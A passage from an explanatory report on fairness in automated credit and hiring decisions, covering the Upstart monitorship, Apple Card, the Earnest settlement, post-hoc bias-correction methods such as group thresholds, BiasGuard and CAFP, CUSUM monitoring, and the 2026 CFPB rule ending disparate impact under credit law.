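Upstart compares the two models batch by batch and would reject the alternative because it is worse in every batch. The monitor instead considers the uncertainty in the current model's average error, which is 500 with a standard error of about 7 points. An alternative that averages 505 is within that range, so the monitor would accept it. For Upstart's real model the standard error was about 10 points, which is why Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed.

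Upstart's comparison is the better way to test whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the difference matters to a lender. The monitor's best evidence on that point came from an experiment with a simplified model. A less discriminatory version was 8.9 points worse on loans from the development period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter, and it did better on two of the five batches. This supports the monitor's view that small differences may disappear in use, but the evidence is limited because the monitor had used data from the later period to choose which variables to remove.

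The monitor's test also has a weakness, because its tolerance shrinks as the lender collects more results and measures the error more precisely. With 15 batches, the permitted loss would have been about 5 points, even though a 10-point loss would cost the lender as much as before. Model 2 would still have passed, but barely. A limit based on the size of the loss would avoid this problem, and some lenders already have one, such as a maximum 5% fall in an accuracy measure. Upstart typically requires a gain of at least one point before it replaces a model, which suggests it considers smaller differences unimportant.

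Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records an impasse on this issue. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and the search itself, but would not accept the monitor's standard for accuracy. It argued that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible.

The monitor warned that a company that insists on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. Developers choose the original model because it scores best on the company's accuracy measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse. The argument is persuasive, but it does not establish how much accuracy the law requires a lender to give up. The monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. The dispute ended before the 2026 change to federal credit discrimination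 rules.

Upstart said its own method could substantially reduce approval disparities. The method trains a second model to detect gaps and feeds the results back to the first. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use it for approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80. For ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, it planned to keep a more traditional search. The monitor did not verify the method's results.

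Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme, which US law allows for disadvantaged groups. It would have offered lower rates based on applicants' neighbourhoods, without retraining the model, and each bank could have chosen whether to join. The monitor and the two groups declined to work on it and expressed no view on its merits.

### Apple Card and the difference between a complaint and a violation

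Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and on what terms, but advertisements described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank". That November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that he had received an Apple Card credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's.

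Within days, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped a rule that made customers wait six months to appeal. It did both long before anyone had established whether the model was biased. Raising the limits required no retraining, but it did not help women who had not complained publicly.

After an investigation, the New York State Department of Financial Services reported in March 2021 that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. It analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain its decision in every complaint the department asked about. Lenders assess each person's own credit record, and in some couples only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same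 terms.

New York's test was narrower than the one Upstart's monitor used, because it compared men and women with similar credit records. The monitor, Relman Colfax, deliberately did not adjust for credit records, because they can themselves cause a gap that another model would reduce. If women have less credit history because mortgages and loans are more often in their husbands' names, New York's comparison would not count the resulting difference as bias. The department's report gives neither the overall approval rates for men and women nor the results of any search for a less discriminatory model. The department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

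The firms also began explaining on the Apple Card website what the bank considers in its decisions. US law requires an explanation for refusals but not for credit limits. In June 2020 the firms started Path to Apple Card, a program that gives some rejected applicants steps to follow, such as reducing debt, and approves those who complete them. By the time of the regulator's report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

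Goldman Sachs also tried to help applicants with little credit history. It let some applicants it would otherwise have rejected share their history of buying Apple devices, and gave those it approved a credit limit of up to $2,500. Because these applicants already faced rejection, sharing the data could not make their outcome worse. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

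### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change how it assesses applicants. The settlement resolved allegations, so no court ruled on whether Earnest had broken the law. Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) lists several alleged problems with its lending:

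- **A college-based variable.** The model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. For one product, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and terms.
- **An automatic refusal.** A "knockout rule" denied some applications because of immigration status.
- **Poor training data.** Earnest trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions.
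- **No testing.** The company did not test its models for disparate impact.
- **Inaccurate explanations.** Some rejection notices gave the wrong reasons, which made it harder for people to understand their own creditworthiness.

Earnest has to stop using both the college default rate and the immigration rule. The rule is easier to remove. According to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), Earnest's process had three stages, and knockout rules rejected applicants early. A fairer scoring model would not have helped those applicants, but a lender can delete a knockout rule without retraining anything. Removing a variable from a trained model usually means refitting the model, and the remaining variables may then reproduce some of its effect, as could happen with the Dutch OxRec tool.

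The company must also set up a governance structure for its models, maintain written policies on AI use, and report regularly to the state, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) also notes. The announced terms do not cap the gap between groups or specify how much accuracy Earnest must give up, so they do not settle the dispute between Upstart and its monitor.

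In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office relies on the state's Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A state can therefore act against a lender's model even when federal regulators are less willing to.

### Closing the gap in mortgage decisions

In a study summarised by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2023) trained a model on US mortgage applications, then closed a much larger gap by retraining it to make approval rates more equal.

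| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants | 17.40 points | 1.46 points |
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Other applicants approved | 148,611 | 157,679 |

The retrained model approved about 11% more people in total, so it narrowed the gap without approving fewer applicants of other races. Its overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points, and its accuracy for Black applicants fell by almost 15. False positives, here meaning people the model approved who were marked as refusals in the data, rose by 362%.

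These figures do not show how many of the new borrowers would default. The model learned from lenders' past decisions, so a "false positive" is someone a lender turned down, who might have repaid. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that lenders should not worry about the lost accuracy if race skewed past decisions. But some of those refusals were presumably sound, and a lender would need repayment data to identify which ones. Upstart's monitor had such data, at least for approved borrowers, so its smaller improvement is a more useful guide to costs.

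Bias in language models is easier to correct, but the correction is less dependable. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave several models real loan applications in which they had varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. Adding an instruction to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap but only reduced the gap in interest rates.

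Similar instructions failed in realistic hiring tests, where newer models tended to favour Black applicants. A lender therefore cannot assume that the 2024 result still applies to the model it uses. It would have to repeat the test with its full application form and compare interest rates as well as approvals.

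## Correction methods tested on models that cannot be retrained

Researchers have used public datasets to test general methods for reducing bias in a finished model. The method with the best evidence gives each group its own decision threshold. It can nearly equalise error rates between groups, often with a modest loss of accuracy, but the deployer needs reliable outcome data and must know each person's group. Two newer methods, BiasGuard and CAFP, avoid group thresholds but do not reduce bias that enters only through proxies for group membership. None of these methods needs access to the model's weights, unlike the activation edits tested on résumé-screening language models.

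### Finding error rates that every group can share

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed how to turn any finished score into decisions that satisfy equalized odds. The deployer works out which combinations of false and true positive rates are achievable for each group. It then picks the combination with the lowest expected loss from errors among those achievable for all groups.

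The invented call centre, for example, has 1,000 applicants. Of the 600 applicants in group A, 300 would succeed in the job, and of the 400 in group B, 160 would. The only possible scores are 2, 4 and 8.

| Who gets an interview | Group A: false positive rate, true positive rate | Group B: false positive rate, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Score of 8 | 18%, 72% | 10%, 60% |
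| Score of 4 or 8 | 36%, 84% | 20%, 70% |
| Everybody | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Thresholds alone cannot equalise both error rates here, because the only pairs of rates the groups share come from interviewing nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues therefore add a lottery. If the call centre interviews a random half of group A's applicants with an 8, both of group A's rates halve, to 9% and 36%. By varying the odds, the call centre can achieve any pair of rates on a straight line between two rows of the table.

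The line between group A's first two rows crosses the line between group B's second and third rows. On group A's line, the true positive rate is four times the false positive rate, and on group B's line, it is 50 points above the false positive rate. If F is the false positive rate in percent, the lines meet where 4F = F + 50, which gives a false positive rate of 16.7% and a true positive rate of 66.7%.

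To reach this point, the call centre interviews 250 randomly chosen people from the 270 in group A who scored 8. In group B, it interviews all 120 people who scored 8 and a randomly chosen two-thirds of the 40 who scored 4. The table compares this rule with three simpler ones. A decision is correct if the call centre interviews someone who would succeed or rejects someone who would not.

| Rule | Interviews, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Correct decisions |
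|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5 for everyone | 270, 120 | 72%, 60% | 18%, 10% | 77.4% |
| Threshold of 5 for A and 3 for B | 270, 160 | 72%, 70% | 18%, 20% | 76.6% |
| Equal true positive rates only | 263, 160 | 70%, 70% | 17.5%, 20% | 76.2% |
| Equalized odds | 250, 147 | 66.7%, 66.7% | 16.7%, 16.7% | 75.7% |

Equalized odds lowers accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, which means about 17 more wrong decisions per 1,000. It randomly denies interviews to 20 people in group A who have the top score, 16 of whom would have succeeded.

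The third rule is a weaker standard that Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity. It requires only that people who would succeed have the same chance of being selected in every group. It needs no lottery when scores are finely graded, but the call centre needs a small one because its tool gives only three scores.

Lotteries are hard to run as well as to explain to a rejected applicant. Narla got different results from otherwise identical runs of Fairlearn's version of this method because the software drew new random numbers each time. Fixing the random seed solved the problem. A deployer would need to do the same, or record each draw, to reproduce a decision on appeal. The second rule in the table avoids these problems, leaves gaps of only 2 points and loses less than half as much accuracy as the lottery, so it is probably the better choice for an employer.

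### What the method costs a lender, and what it needs

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They imagined a lender that profits from borrowers whose chance of defaulting is below 18%, and compared its profits under different rules with the most it could earn.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for every race | 99.3% |
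| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs the lender far more than equal opportunity because the lender's decisions must be as inaccurate for every group as they are for the group whose repayment the scores predict worst. The scores were most accurate for white borrowers, but the lender cannot use that extra accuracy. Getting a loan also became slightly harder for people of every race who would repay it.

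The ranking of the rules is more informative than the percentages, because the researchers counted a default on any of a person's accounts. They chose this measure to make the differences easier to see. At a common cut-off score, about 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, while the risk of default on a single new loan was about 2%.

The method needs three kinds of information, and many deployers lack at least one.

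- **Scores.** A deployer that sees only yes or no can still run lotteries, but they work less well. The call centre's best equalized-odds rule would then make 74.3% of decisions correctly instead of 75.7%. Some deployers know even less about their tools. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the hiring process at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, and found that it lacked key information about how its vendor's software matches candidates to jobs and how the vendor evaluates it.
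- **True outcomes.** The deployer must know how people in each group turned out, including people it would normally reject. It needs only total counts for each combination of score, group and outcome, so a vendor could supply these without handing over personal records.
- **Group membership.** The deployer must know which threshold to apply to each person. Most US lenders can only estimate an applicant's race, and whether they may use it in this way is a separate legal question.

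Hardt and colleagues recommend the method only when a deployer can no longer improve the features or collect more data. They also argue that it gives decision-makers a useful incentive to invest in better predictions, because inaccurate ones harm them. This argument is weaker when a vendor controls the model, because inaccurate predictions harm the deployer but only the vendor can improve them. The incentive then works only if the deployer can demand a better model or switch vendors.

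### Thresholds compared with fairness training

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a finished model can work nearly as well as training a fair one, provided the model's scores are close to the best possible. Suppose that, at every threshold, a score's true and false positive rates in each group are within 1 percentage point of those of the best possible score. Then the best equalized-odds rule built from that score has an error rate at most about 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best equalized-odds rule of any kind.

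Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested how well such corrections work in practice. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five of them from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models predicted outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance coverage, and the main tests compared four racial groups. Some models had ordinary training. Others used methods that alter the training data or build a fairness rule into training, which a deployer cannot do without access to the training process.

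Such models are hard to compare directly when one is more accurate and the other is fairer. Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a 20-point gap in error rates, and a fairness-trained model is 79% accurate with a 5-point gap. Cruz and Hardt compare them by "unprocessing" the fairness-trained model, which means choosing new thresholds that maximise its accuracy and ignore fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 81%, its underlying scores are worse than the ordinary model's. They would then expect the ordinary model, with thresholds set to allow a 5-point gap, to match or beat the fairness-trained model's 79%.

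For each dataset, the researchers took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and set group thresholds for each permitted gap between groups. Within the margin of error, the result was at least as accurate as every other model they had trained at the same level of fairness. Setting the thresholds took little computing time, whereas one of the strongest alternative methods took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. This is good evidence that a deployer with an accurate model loses little by being unable to retrain it for fairness.

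The finding, however, concerns the most accurate of 1,000 models on each dataset, while a deployer usually has one model from its vendor. If that model predicts poorly, adjusting its thresholds cannot recover information that its scores lack. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, which apparently helped it predict better.

Cruz and Hardt also tested only tabular data (data in rows and columns), so the result may not apply to face recognition or to language models that read résumés. They judged fairness only by equal error rates. A deployer that wants equal selection rates, or doubts whether error rates are the right target, would need other evidence.

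### BiasGuard and the model that never sees the protected attribute

BiasGuard changes individual predictions instead of thresholds. Cohen-Inger and colleagues designed it for models that a deployer can query but not alter. It works as follows for a woman applying for a job:

1. BiasGuard copies the application and changes only the applicant's sex.
2. The model scores both versions. Suppose it gives the woman 0.46 and the otherwise identical man 0.54.
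3. BiasGuard rounds both scores to a yes or no. If the answers match, it keeps the original score and stops. Here they differ, because 0.46 rounds to no and 0.54 to yes.
4. A second program, trained to invent realistic applicants, supplies several men who closely resemble her. The model scores them, and their average is, say, 0.56.
5. BiasGuard averages that figure with her original score. The result is 0.51, so she gets a yes.

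The researchers tested BiasGuard on five datasets. The table shows the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, using BiasGuard's best setting for each dataset.

| Dataset and protected attribute | No correction | BiasGuard | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, sex | 3.3 points | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Surgery, age | 7.2 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Recruitment (synthetic data), sex | 8.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
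| Census income, race | 5.7 | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| COMPAS, sex | 13.5 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

The reported 31% improvement in fairness is the average of the five proportional reductions in the BiasGuard column. It uses the best setting for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results, which slightly overstates the improvement, but any single setting would still give about 30%. The reported accuracy loss is small, at 0.09%. However, most of the gaps were modest to begin with, and on census income the improvement was only 0.6 points.

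Cohen-Inger and colleagues conclude that BiasGuard is better than group thresholds, which they report made fairness 16% worse on average. That average depends heavily on the census income dataset, where group thresholds more than doubled the fairness gap. Group thresholds narrowed the gap on three of the five datasets, and on COMPAS the remaining gap was half as large as with BiasGuard.

The comparison may also have been unfair. On all five datasets, the threshold method brought the two groups' selection rates to within about 6% of each other. This suggests the researchers set it to equalise selection rates, then judged it on error rates. If so, the results are weak evidence of how thresholds set for equalized odds would perform.

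A more serious limitation is that BiasGuard never intervenes if the model does not take the protected attribute as an input. This follows from its third step, because changing an attribute the model does not use cannot change the score, so the two answers always match. The call centre's tool uses distance from the office, a proxy for race, but not race itself. BiasGuard would therefore change none of the tool's decisions and leave the 12-point gap in true positive rates unchanged.

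The same would be true of racial bias in the real COMPAS tool and in US credit models, neither of which uses race. BiasGuard can also miss direct bias. If being a woman lowers an applicant's score from 0.45 to 0.30, both scores round to "no", so the check finds no bias.

### Corrections that treat every group alike

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026), short for Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions, uses a simpler version of the same idea. The model scores every applicant twice, once with each value of the protected attribute, and the deployer averages the two scores. The woman in the BiasGuard example and an otherwise identical man would both get 0.50. The deployer doesn't need to know anyone's actual group and applies the same formula and threshold to everyone.

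Arévalo and Oliva tested CAFP on three datasets and three types of model. The table gives the results for XGBoost, a widely used type of model for tabular data. Each cell shows the error-rate gap, followed by accuracy.

| Dataset and protected attribute | No correction | Equalized-odds thresholds | CAFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 7.3 points, 86.9% | 0.2 points, 84.4% | 4.7 points, 86.8% |
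| COMPAS, race | 15.0 points, 66.2% | 0.4 points, 62.4% | 11.0 points, 65.6% |
| German credit, age | 5.3 points, 74.8% | 2.2 points, 72.9% | 2.0 points, 74.9% |

The thresholds removed more of the gap on the two larger datasets but lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. CAFP barely lowered accuracy but left most of the gap on those datasets. Its effect depends on how heavily a model relies on the protected attribute itself. On the census income dataset, it cut the gap from 9.6 points to 0.8 for one type of model, but only from 8.5 to 7.9 for another.

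The researchers trained the models behind these figures with the protected attribute as an input. CAFP has no effect on a model that lacks this input, because the two scores are then identical. A US lender whose model excludes race would therefore gain nothing from CAFP, and including race would create a larger legal problem than an error-rate gap.

Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that proxies for the protected attribute can remain, but they also claim a guarantee that does not hold when proxies remain. According to one of their theorems, the gap in error rates after averaging is at most half the average change in score when the protected attribute changes. They suggest that deployers use this limit to certify a model as fair.

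The call centre's tool gives capable applicants an average score of 6.6 in group A and 5.8 in group B, so capable applicants in the two groups have different chances of an interview. Yet the theorem implies no gap, because the average change is zero. The theorem therefore cannot hold for models that use proxies, and a deployer should not rely on it for certification.

Multiaccuracy, which Kim, Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, can correct bias from proxies without using group thresholds. It requires a model's predictions to be right on average for every subgroup that a second program can identify from the features. The second program looks for a pattern in the model's errors, using data on people whose outcomes are known. The deployer adjusts the scores to remove the pattern, then repeats the search until the program finds no substantial pattern.

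Suppose the call centre switches to home-working jobs, then follows up 100 applicants who live far away and scored 2. It finds that 53 of them can do the job, not the expected 20. The correction would raise the score of every similar applicant from 2 to 5.3, which is above the threshold of 5. This would help group B most, even though the rule uses distance, not race.

The method still requires the features and outcomes of people the deployer would normally reject. It corrects scores but does not aim to equalize error rates. If groups have different base rates, their error rates can still differ after the scores become accurate, for the reasons identified in the COMPAS dispute.

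### When a correction widens the gap

Narla tested Fairlearn's group thresholds in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, credit, education, healthcare and other fields. In the main comparison, the software set thresholds to equalize selection rates. The gap between groups narrowed in 9 of the 14 tests where it had been above 20 percentage points before correction, and widened in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5 points.

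The first count understates how reliably the method works on large gaps, because measurement problems explain the five failures. Four came from groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. In one COMPAS test, the gap appeared to grow from 54.5 to 71.4 points, but with those groups excluded it fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points.

The fifth failure came from choosing thresholds on the same student records used to train the model. The model had fitted those records perfectly, so its scores looked much more reliable than they were. With these thresholds, the gap on new records rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on records the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points. A deployer can avoid this mistake by choosing thresholds on its own recent cases, as long as the vendor did not train the model on them.

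The evidence that correction harms nearly fair models is weaker. It comes from four tests on two datasets, and the gap grew only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.9 points, from 0.5 to 1.6 and from 0.9 to 3.1. The two larger increases concern loans to different types of business, not to people of different races or sexes. Narla is an independent researcher working alone, and two of the eight evaluations use the same data. The results support measuring the gap before deciding whether to correct it, but they don't establish a reliable cut-off below which correction does harm.

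A deployer should also check how a correction narrowed the gap. In data from the lender Lending Club, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. After correction, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4% overall, although only about 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Low-income borrowers would have been worse off than before. Part of the increase came from how Narla set up the software, which also changed how it balanced false predictions of default against missed defaults.

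Averages for a whole group can also hide harm to its subgroups. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identified cases where rules meant to increase fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off. Checking subgroups takes skill that deployers may lack. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) studied 13 fairness toolkits and found that their users generally did not know how to validate the results after applying a correction.

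### Biased outcomes make a biased system look fair

Equalized odds compares decisions with recorded outcomes, so it inherits any bias in the records. Suppose groups A and B each contain 160 people who would do a job well. Managers record all 160 in group A as successes but only 120 in group B, because they underrate the other 40. A tool corrected to satisfy equalized odds selects half of the recorded successes and 10% of the recorded failures in each group.

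An audit based on these records would find a true positive rate of 50% in both groups. The tool actually selects 80 of the 160 capable people in group A, but only 64 of the 160 in group B (half of the 120 whom managers rated correctly, plus 10% of the 40 they underrated). The true rates are therefore 50% and 40%, and no adjustment based on the same records would reveal the difference.

This problem arose in practice with a healthcare algorithm that Baumann describes. It used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed, and favoured white patients over Black patients because costs were a poor measure of need. Rearrest has a similar weakness as a measure of reoffending.

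Researchers can check for hiring bias with an audit study of employers, such as the paired-résumé test. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large audit study of age discrimination to test a common correction, which resamples the training data until each group has the same rate of positive outcomes. By the usual measures, the corrected models sometimes appeared to treat age groups equally, but when the researchers used the audit study to measure the disparity properly, it was about 10%.

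Resampling requires retraining, so a deployer with a fixed model could not have used it. The measurement problem also applies to group thresholds, since a deployer would choose and test them using the same kind of records. Sariola and colleagues found that estimating how employers would have treated each applicant at a different age could overcome this problem. Few employers have the data for such estimates, but those without it could have several trained reviewers assess a sample of applications with names and dates removed, then compare those judgements with the recorded outcomes.

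Even unbiased outcome data are not enough to show whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that no test based only on scores, outcomes and group membership can tell apart. In the first, the most accurate score uses the protected attribute or a stand-in, such as the language someone speaks at home. In the second, it uses only wealth, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. To distinguish the two situations, a deployer has to know which features the model uses and why they predict the outcome, information that vendors often keep secret.

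A tool can also appear unbiased because it is inaccurate. One that picks applicants at random has equal error rates for every group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, calls this an "Illusion of Neutrality" and warns that audits often assume a tool is competent. An employer should therefore test whether a tool can distinguish strong applicants from weak ones before treating a small gap between groups as evidence of fairness.

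### Monitoring with a cumulative-sum alarm

Thresholds that work at first may stop working when applicants, jobs or the model change. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm can detect slow changes because it adds up small excesses in the gap over time. An alarm that checks each month's gap separately misses slow changes if its limit is high and causes many false alarms if its limit is low.

Narla's version treats a gap in selection rates of up to 10 percentage points as acceptable and allows 1 more point of slack. Each month, the deployer subtracts 11 from the gap and adds the result to a running total, which never falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the total passes 10.

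| Month | Gap, in points | Gap minus 11 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 5 | 12 (alarm) |

The slightly high gap in month 2 has no lasting effect, but three high months in a row set off the alarm. A monthly alarm with a 20-point limit would never have gone off.

Narla tested the alarm on 21 corrected models, using simulated data in which each model gradually lost 60% of its improvement. The alarm flagged nine models almost immediately because correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points. It flagged five more within seven or eight steps of the start of the decline. It never flagged the other seven, most of which had small gaps throughout. The test shows that the calculation works as intended, but not how often it would give false alarms on real applicants.

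A small deployer could get frequent false alarms. If 200 people from each group apply every month, and the true selection rates are 45% and 30%, the measured gap has a standard error of almost 5 points, so one point of slack is far too little. The deployer could use quarterly figures, allow more slack or raise the alarm level, but it would then take longer to detect real changes.

Selection rates are convenient to monitor because they are available immediately, without waiting for outcomes. But they don't reveal some of the most harmful changes, such as the call centre's switch to home-working jobs, which left its selection rates the same. To detect that change, the call centre would have to track error rates, which means waiting a year for each result and hiring some of the people its tool recommends rejecting.

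## The 2026 change to US credit discrimination rules

For almost 50 years, a US lender could break federal credit rules if its policies had unequal results, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) abandoned that position in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Lenders now have less reason to look for fairer models, although housing law, state law and private lawsuits still expose them to claims about unequal results. The main legal obstacle to correcting a finished model, which predates the rule, is that setting a separate threshold for each race means using race to decide who gets credit.

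### The effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination based on sex or marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the Act. From 1977 it stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" (another name for disparate impact) like the one the Supreme Court applied to employers in *Griggs*.

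*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, quotes the official commentary on the test. A claim followed the same three steps as under Title VII: a gap between groups, the lender's legitimate business need, and a less discriminatory alternative that could reasonably meet that need equally well.

The commentary's example was a minimum income for an overdraft. Suppose that 60% of men who apply meet the minimum but only 42% of women do, so women qualify at 70% of the men's rate. The lender might answer that people below the minimum default more often. An applicant could still win by showing that a limit on existing debt predicts default equally well, and that 58% of men and 52% of women would qualify under it, which raises the women's rate to about 90% of the men's.

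The third step gave lenders a legal reason to search for alternatives, which is what Upstart's monitor did. This step applied even if the lender had bought the model and did not know why it treated groups differently.

### The executive order and the new rule

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order required agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority and to review their pending cases. It could not repeal a statute or stop private lawsuits, so its effect depended on how the agencies carried it out.

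The EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers could still sue, but without an EEOC investigation, which can obtain an employer's selection data before a lawsuit begins. In 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's version of the test, and the EEOC moved to withdraw its hiring guidelines. The EEOC cannot remove disparate impact from Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The credit statute has no such passage, so the CFPB had more freedom to remove disparate impact from its credit rules.

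The bureau proposed its rule in November 2025 and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged and published the final rule on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Act does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion is now unlawful only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

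The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lend on special terms to disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. A programme based on another protected characteristic, such as age, needs evidence that the lender would otherwise have refused each borrower because of that characteristic.

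Other agencies followed. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August 2026, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The same month, seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose programmes, Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

### Does the Act cover unintended discrimination?

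The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers disparate impact. The bureau bases its argument on comparing the statute's wording with that of other laws the Court has ruled on.

| Law | Relevant wording | Does it cover disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, on jobs | Bars practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status | Yes (1971) |
| Age discrimination law, on workers' status | Same phrase as Title VII | Yes (2005) |
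| Age discrimination law, on hiring and firing | Bars discrimination "because of" age | No (2005) |
| Fair Housing Act, on sales and rentals | Bars acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home | Yes (2015) |
| Fair Housing Act, on property loans | Bars discrimination "because of" race | Yes (2015) |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Bars discrimination "on the basis of" race | Undecided |

In most rows of the table, the Court found disparate impact liability where the statute's wording refers to the consequences of an action. The credit statute has no such wording, so the bureau concludes that it covers only intentional discrimination.

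The critics' best textual evidence is the provision on property loans. Like the credit statute, it concerns lending and has no wording about consequences, yet the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that it covers disparate impact. The bureau replies that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law banned only intentional discrimination. The credit statute's exemptions, by contrast, let lenders ask about or use characteristics such as age and marital status directly. The distinction is coherent, but a judge could reasonably reject it because the Court explained its decision on property loans so briefly.

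The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in the first lawsuit against the rule, also points out that *Griggs* used the phrase "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact. This is weaker evidence, because *Griggs* used "because of" in the same way.

The critics have a stronger case on what Congress intended. In its report on the 1976 Act, a Senate committee said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and use *Griggs* as a guide. Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, so supporters of the rule have a weak objection when they point out that the key wording dates from 1974, before the report. The bureau's better answer is that Congress votes on the text of a law and not on committee reports.

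Decades of practice also favour the critics. Eight federal bodies, including the Justice Department, agreed in 1994 that the Act covered disparate impact, and bills to limit the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. The CFPB answers that Congress's failure to change a law is weak evidence of what the law means, and that the courts had never settled the question. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate impact claims about credit with little analysis, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more had only assumed that such claims were possible. In housing, by contrast, all nine appeals courts that considered the question had accepted disparate impact claims before Congress amended the housing law.

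The bureau also fears that lenders will consider race to avoid liability, and that uncertainty will deter them from trying new models. Opponents replied that it had given no examples of lenders considering race for this reason. They also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. That objection is powerful when the model comes from a vendor, since possibly nobody at the vendor or the lender intended the gap or even knew about it. The bureau responded that Congress chose the wording and policy cannot override it.

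Overall, the critics better explain what Congress wanted, but the bureau's reading of the statute's wording is defensible. The current Supreme Court gives most weight to wording. The lawyers at Consumer Finance Monitor expect the question to reach the Court and think its conservative majority may well agree with the bureau.

### The lawsuits against the rule

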